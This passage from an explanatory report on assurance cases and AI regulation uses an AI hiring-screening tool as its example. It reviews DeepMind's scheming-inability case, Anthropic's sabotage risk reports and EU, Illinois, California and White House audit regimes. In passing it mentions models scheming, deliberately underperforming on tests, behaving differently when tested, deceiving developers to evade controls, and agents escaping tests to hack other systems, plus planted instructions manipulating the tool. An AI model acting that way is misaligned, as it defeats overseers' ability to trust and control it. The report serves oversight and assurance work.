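A strong female applicant whom the tool marks "decline" would then still reach a recruiter. Without the condition, recruiters might fill the vacancy before they got to her application. Recruiters should also not see the tool's marks, because they may defer to them. The company can check whether recruiters defer to the marks by comparing their decisions with and without the marks on a random sample of applications.

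The narrower claim would require reading every application the tool declines, about 15,600 a year. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,300 hours, which gives the company a good reason to collect the missing data.

### Events that reopen the case

The case describes one version of the tool at one employer, so the company should list in advance the changes that would make it out of date:

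| Event | What the company must repeat or check |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, or someone edits the prompt | Functional, bias and red-team tests, including the two known attacks |
| The company adds a new way to apply | Name removal and logging on the new route |
| Scans rise from 15% of applications to 25% | The functional test, with enough scans to measure their error rate |
| The monthly check sets off an alarm | The functional test, once programmers have found the cause |
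| Someone finds a new way to manipulate the tool | The red-team test, after a repair |
| A recruiter finds an error in the job description | The recruiters' judgements, and every test that relied on them |

The company can resubmit a fixed set of old applications every week to catch unannounced changes to the model. After any of these events, recruiters should read every application until the company has repeated the necessary tests.

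Richard and colleagues recommend setting expiry conditions for evidence and making someone responsible for each remaining uncertainty. For example, the head of recruitment could be responsible for the doubt about new tricks and review it every three months. Barrett and colleagues add that a developer needs a quick way to investigate defeaters that appear after release, starting with the most serious.

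### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

An assurance case starts with the conclusion its writers hope to reach, which is a danger. The best-known example is the RAF Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

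Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he said that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. When officials signed it off, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

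The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave found the same attitude in other military safety cases. Their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so the cases became "self-fulfilling prophesies". He warned that GSN can encourage this, because the top goal states the desired answer. He had also seen diagrams several yards long and thought such complexity gave people false comfort.

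The logistics company's case is open to the same criticism. The company wants to use the tool, pays the people who write the case and has put "fit for first-round screening" at the top. An employee whose job is to complete the diagram will naturally look for results that fit it. The tender study has a similar weakness, since it concludes from a small test of consistency that the government could safely adopt the system.

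### Replies to the criticism

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended shorter cases, written in-house with a major role for front-line staff. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to stress that their purpose is to manage risk rather than assume safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea of risk cases. But DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, reports that the inquiry led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

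Another reply is to make the search for objections part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching systematically for defeaters and recording the results. It also describes the "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. For the screening tool, someone outside the project could use the same evidence to argue that the tool is unfit for first-round screening. The company might prefer to leave the 22 and 8 football pairs in an appendix, but that person would probably begin with them.

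But people who want a project to succeed may also overlook its defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that finding defeaters takes a lot of work and relies on analysts who are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. It offers a checklist of known types to make the search more thorough.

Regular updating is meant to prevent a case from sitting unused, another of Haddon-Cave's complaints. Such updating is still rare for AI, judging by how few studies in Lee and colleagues' review connect claims to monitoring. Even a recent case can be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to July 15, a delay that now seems long.

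There is also a dispute about whether safety cases reduce accidents. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators, including one by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that published data from the North Sea oil and gas industry do not support her criticism, and that she gives the Nimrod too much weight. But accident figures from one industry are hard to interpret because companies usually adopt safety cases alongside other reforms. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that requiring an assurance case will by itself make an AI system safer.

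### Independent review of cases for advanced AI models

There is better evidence that outside reviewers find mistakes in a case. One example is Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
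2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how six reviewers examined this case. Each reviewer worked on it about one day a week for three months, which came to about four person-months for the whole group. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another, and later wrote three countercases.

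The reviewers praised the clear structure and the open publication of the tests, and noted that DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself. But they questioned the first step of the argument. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth, so a single bad change can apparently get past ordinary oversight and do great damage.

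The CrowdStrike example is a serious objection. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

They also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed.

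Compared with the pattern for the screening tool, DeepMind's case has a clear claim, an explicit argument and test evidence. However, according to the reviewers, it has several gaps:

- It does not define "severe harm".
- It does not make clear whether the claim covers only the model or also its tools and memory.
- It does not specify which results would make the case invalid.
- It leaves defeaters open without explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

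The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on release or had written it only as research. If it was only research, some of these gaps matter less. Bloomfield helped invent the approach that the reviewers used, so the review is not a neutral test of the method.

Anthropic has published similar arguments as risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models taking actions that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. The conditions for reopening the case are therefore especially important.

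METR's later reviews found more problems with Anthropic's reasoning than with how it presented its evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 was generally clear, but questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. These findings fit Richard and colleagues' view that the argument is often the weakest part of a case.

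Outside review is not yet routine. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, to request external review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz reports that the trust did not request external review of the August report.

Feakins and colleagues raise the more basic objection that cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to release a model, and treat it as safe because its developer found no serious problem in tests. Aircraft makers also test their engines, but their safety cases rely on design decisions made years earlier. An AI developer could similarly explain which dangerous material it removed from the training data and how it checked the effect. The screening tool's case has the same weakness, because almost all of its evidence comes from testing the finished tool.

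The logistics company cannot fill that gap alone, because it did not build the language model. A safety case from the supplier would help, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models do not provide such cases to customers. The company therefore has to treat the model's design and training as unknown, and rely on its own tests and its recruiters to catch the model's mistakes.

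## What regulators ask for and accept

Few regulators require an assurance case. Most AI laws require certain tests, certain documents or an outside check, and leave companies to work out how to combine this evidence. Most also apply to either the screening tool or the language model inside it, but not both.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act counts hiring as a high-risk use, and its list specifically includes software that filters job applications. If the logistics company operated in the EU, it would be the tool's "provider", because it built the system and put it into service under its own name. It would have these duties:

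| Kind of evidence | What the AI Act requires of the provider |
|---|---|
| Unit tests | No duty by name, but written test procedures, test logs, and signed and dated test reports |
| Functional tests | Tests before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and a statement of accuracy in the instructions for use |
| Bias tests | A check of the data for likely biases, and a record of the metrics used for potentially discriminatory impacts |
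| Red-team tests | Resistance to attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, with the method of testing left open |
| Monitoring | A plan for collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's life, and reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

The company's functional test would fit these rules well, since the company fixed its 5% limit before it saw any results. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a limit, so a company that chose 20% in advance would also have followed the right procedure, and its tool might still be unfit for use. European technical standards may eventually narrow the range of limits a company can choose.

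All this evidence goes into the technical documentation, where the provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. The provider must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, then sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration is like the top claim of an assurance case, but the provider doesn't have to set out the steps between it and the test reports. The logistics company could file its inconclusive bias test without explaining why it considered that result good enough.

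The provider of a hiring tool checks its own file, so the tool can reach the market before any outsider has verified anything. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need outside approval. The law firm Cooley sees the Act's duties as part of a worldwide push for documented and verifiable compliance, but for hiring tools that description fits only the documentation.

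National authorities can later demand the file and the data, and sometimes the source code. They can order the company to correct or withdraw the tool, and can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply to a system already in use when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a screening tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid them for years, unless a change such as a new language model counts as significant.

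### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one the logistics company rents. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, and the Act expressly requires the evaluation to include adversarial testing, another name for red-teaming. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

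Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can run its own evaluations and appoint independent experts to help, so it does not have to rely on the provider's tests as evidence. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines, with the same upper limit of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show compliance by other means. Signatories with the riskiest models choose from methods that include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. They also monitor each model after release. They bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

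Before release, they also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The report comes close to an assurance case, because it has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked such conditions, as its outside reviewers noted.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help a reader see what the test was like but reveal little about how often the model fails. Even if the model failed on 45% of inputs, five random samples would include no failures about 5% of the time. The AI Office can request more samples, and a careful reviewer would usually need them.

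Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped before hacking other systems (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). However, the exemption for testing before release excludes tests in real-world conditions.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The screening tool's supplier might be covered, but the logistics company would not.

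From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control. The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year.

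The crucial question is whether the auditor judges the test results or only checks that the developer followed its own rules. The Act calls for an "audit of compliance", and the auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest

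The Illinois General Assembly let developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the audit provisions don't require the auditor to rerun a test or judge its quality. Suppose a developer's framework promises to try 300 prompts asking for help with a cyberattack, and to release the model if none succeeds. The auditor finds records of 300 failed attempts and the right manager's signature. The developer has complied, but the model could still help with up to about 1% of such prompts, and with more if it recognised that it was being tested.

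Other parts of the Act support a broader audit. The auditor checks compliance with the section that bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could reasonably conclude that checking a statement such as "our tests found no dangerous capability" requires examining the tests. The auditor also has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. When the Act describes federal audits that could replace its own, it refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks".

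Lawyers emphasise different parts of the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an annual compliance audit, while Cooley expects AI audits to verify that safeguards work. The compliance reading fits the text better. An auditor has legal grounds to examine the evidence behind a developer's public statements, but could check only the developer's procedures and still write a report containing everything the Act requires.

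There is a reasonable case for auditing a developer's testing procedures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Competent auditors should agree on whether a developer ran 300 prompts, even if they disagree on whether 300 are enough. A procedural audit also makes it harder for the developer to skip an inconvenient test or change a threshold after seeing the result.

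#### Independence and publication

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the results. The developer still chooses whom to hire each year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

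The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. The state also receives a redacted copy, and the developer may still make redactions when officials request access. Officials may therefore be unable to check whether the auditor's conclusions follow from the evidence.

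#### Incidents and penalties

The Act requires some monitoring. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months.

The definition of an incident leaves gaps, however. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An agent escaping a test and hacking another company might not count either, if it injured nobody, did not deceive its developer and did no catastrophic damage.

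Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lists failing to have the audit done as a violation. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's limit of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, 100 times the higher Illinois maximum.

A developer does not have to withdraw a model or follow the auditor's recommendations after an unfavorable audit report. But Cooley warns developers that the findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. That risk gives developers a reason to fix problems early, but also to prefer auditors who write little down.

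### California's rules for auditors

California has started with the auditors instead. Its SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), concerns "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that assess whether AI systems comply with state law. A state agency has to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for these organisations.

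A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit. The coalition has an interest in presenting the laws favourably, since its staff testified at hearings on them. CIO Dive adds that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

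Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. California will have a register, but it does not require its large developers to hire anyone on it. Its existing law on advanced AI requires a published framework, transparency reports and incident reports, but no audit.

Nobody can yet tell which kinds of test a California auditor will have to examine, because that depends on the working groups. If their standards cover only qualifications and conflicts of interest, a registered auditor could still accept a functional test that used the wrong sample. The state may learn from experience, however, through the annual reports that a late-August version of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, required each designated organisation to send to the agency and the legislature.

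Virginia is at an earlier stage. The Transparency Coalition reports that a new law there directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

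1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

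This is a sensible chain of responsibility, and its second and fourth layers address the risk that nobody acts on a monitoring alarm. But the accord does not specify what evidence would show that a control works. One auditor might read the company's policy on cyberattacks, another might run a simulated attack to see whether the internal team notices, and both could report that they had assessed the controls.

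The companies have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by December 31, 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors will therefore start before the standards they need are due, and they have no deadline for finishing.

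The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no way to enforce it. The text leaves room for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Until such legislation passes, a company that hires a weak auditor risks only its reputation.

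Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from the accreditation and minimum qualifications the article recommends.

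The complaint is sound despite that interest. Illinois shows that a legislature can at least ban financial ties and payment that depends on the result. The accord bans neither. It also accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so the companies may argue that the evaluators already embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI satisfy it. The proposed remedy, accreditation, deserves more caution. It could keep out firms with poor methods, but it could also exclude small technical groups that are better at finding dangerous behaviour than at following audit rules.

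### Pairing a controls audit with tests

Desai praises one private scheme that combines the two skills. The AICPA, the main US body for accountants, offers it with AIUC, a start-up that sets standards for AI agents and insures them. The scheme pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. In the fuller version, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. For a supplier of hiring software, the accountant might check that only authorised staff could change the prompt, and sample past changes to see who approved them. These checks would not reveal whether a planted instruction could change the mark the tool gives. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent, including attacks, and testers repeat them every quarter.

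Pairing technical tests with change controls is an improvement because each covers a weakness of the other. A technical test is weak evidence of how the system will behave next month if any employee can edit the prompt. Strict change control limits such edits, but it doesn't show whether the approved prompt is easy to manipulate, which a technical test can check.

A faulty update made just after a quarterly test could still affect nearly all of the 5,000 or so applications the logistics company receives before the next one. A better rule would also require a new test after every change to the model or prompt.

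The two reports are also not an assurance case by themselves. The accountant may have examined only one part of the supplier's business, and the testers may have tested a differently configured agent, so someone must argue that both results apply to the version a customer uses. The logistics company could accept both reports as evidence about its supplier's controls and the agent's resistance to known attacks, but it would still need its own test to show that the tool declines at most 5% of strong applicants.

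A supplier that fails a certification audit can lose its certificate and perhaps some customers, but failing does not break the law. The risk of losing customers may be enough to make suppliers comply when large customers insist on certification, but it does little to protect job applicants, who do not choose the software.

### The combined file for automated vehicles

Regulators of automated vehicles already require something close to a full assurance case. Under the EU's *Implementing Regulation 2022/1426* (2022), the maker of a fully automated vehicle, such as a driverless shuttle, must satisfy a public authority before selling it. The authority combines several kinds of evidence:

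| Part of the assessment | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Audit of the safety management system | Whether the manufacturer can find and manage risks throughout the vehicle's life |
| Safety concept | An explanation of how the design keeps the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, both when it works normally and when something breaks |
| Simulations | Results for many situations, with evidence that the simulator predicts real behaviour |
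| Track and road tests | A direct check of selected situations, and of what the documents claim |
| Reports from vehicles in use | Crashes and other safety problems that earlier evidence missed |

The regulation's suggested target of about one death per 10 million hours of operation also shows why different kinds of evidence have to be combined. By the rule of 3 / *n*, supporting that target with testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years to reach that total, and any major change to the software could make the manufacturer start again.

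Manufacturers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence. They analyse what could go wrong, simulate dangerous situations, check the simulator against real vehicles and keep collecting data after release. The simulator check is especially useful, and OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with rates in real use. However, few AI laws require evidence that a test predicts what happens outside the test.

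The consequences are also more severe than under most AI laws. If the authority finds the evidence unconvincing, the manufacturer cannot sell the vehicle. Authorities can later order a recall, and the Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle under the EU's general rules on vehicle approval.

The method would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A shuttle has a defined route or area, human drivers provide a baseline, and a crash is usually obvious. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, and many of its failures are hard to recognise. The screening tool is in between. It does one job for one employer, and recruiters provide a baseline, but a wrongly declined applicant is harder to notice than a crash.

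### Which evidence each regime requires

The table also includes New York City's Local Law 144, with its compulsory bias audit:

| Regime | Unit tests | Functional tests | Bias tests | Red-team tests | Monitoring | One joined argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not named | Required | Data checks and metrics | Resistance to attack required, method open | Required | No, a file and a declaration |
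| EU AI Act and code, models with systemic risk | Not named | Required in the form of model evaluations | Not a standard part | Required | Required | Nearly, a written justification |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not named | Up to the developer's framework | Not required | Up to the developer's framework | Incident reports and risk summaries | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set |
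| White House accord | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Promised, method open | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Not required | Not required | Required every year | Not required | Not required | No |
| AICPA and AIUC scheme | Not named | Technical tests of the agent | Not a group comparison | Included | Quarterly retests | No, two reports |
| EU automated vehicles | Not named | Required | Not required | Dangerous situations, but no free search for attacks | Required | Yes |

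Unit tests are missing most often because none of these regimes requires them by name. Regulators can reasonably leave most unit tests to programmers. The exception is tests of the code that records incidents and decisions, because an auditor who checks only whether the company filed its reports on time will not notice an incomplete log.

Bias tests appear in the rules on hiring and other high-risk uses, but the rules for the most advanced models concentrate on catastrophes and hardly mention such tests. The logistics company's supplier could therefore pass an Illinois audit without comparing how its model treats women and men, and the company would have to make that comparison itself.
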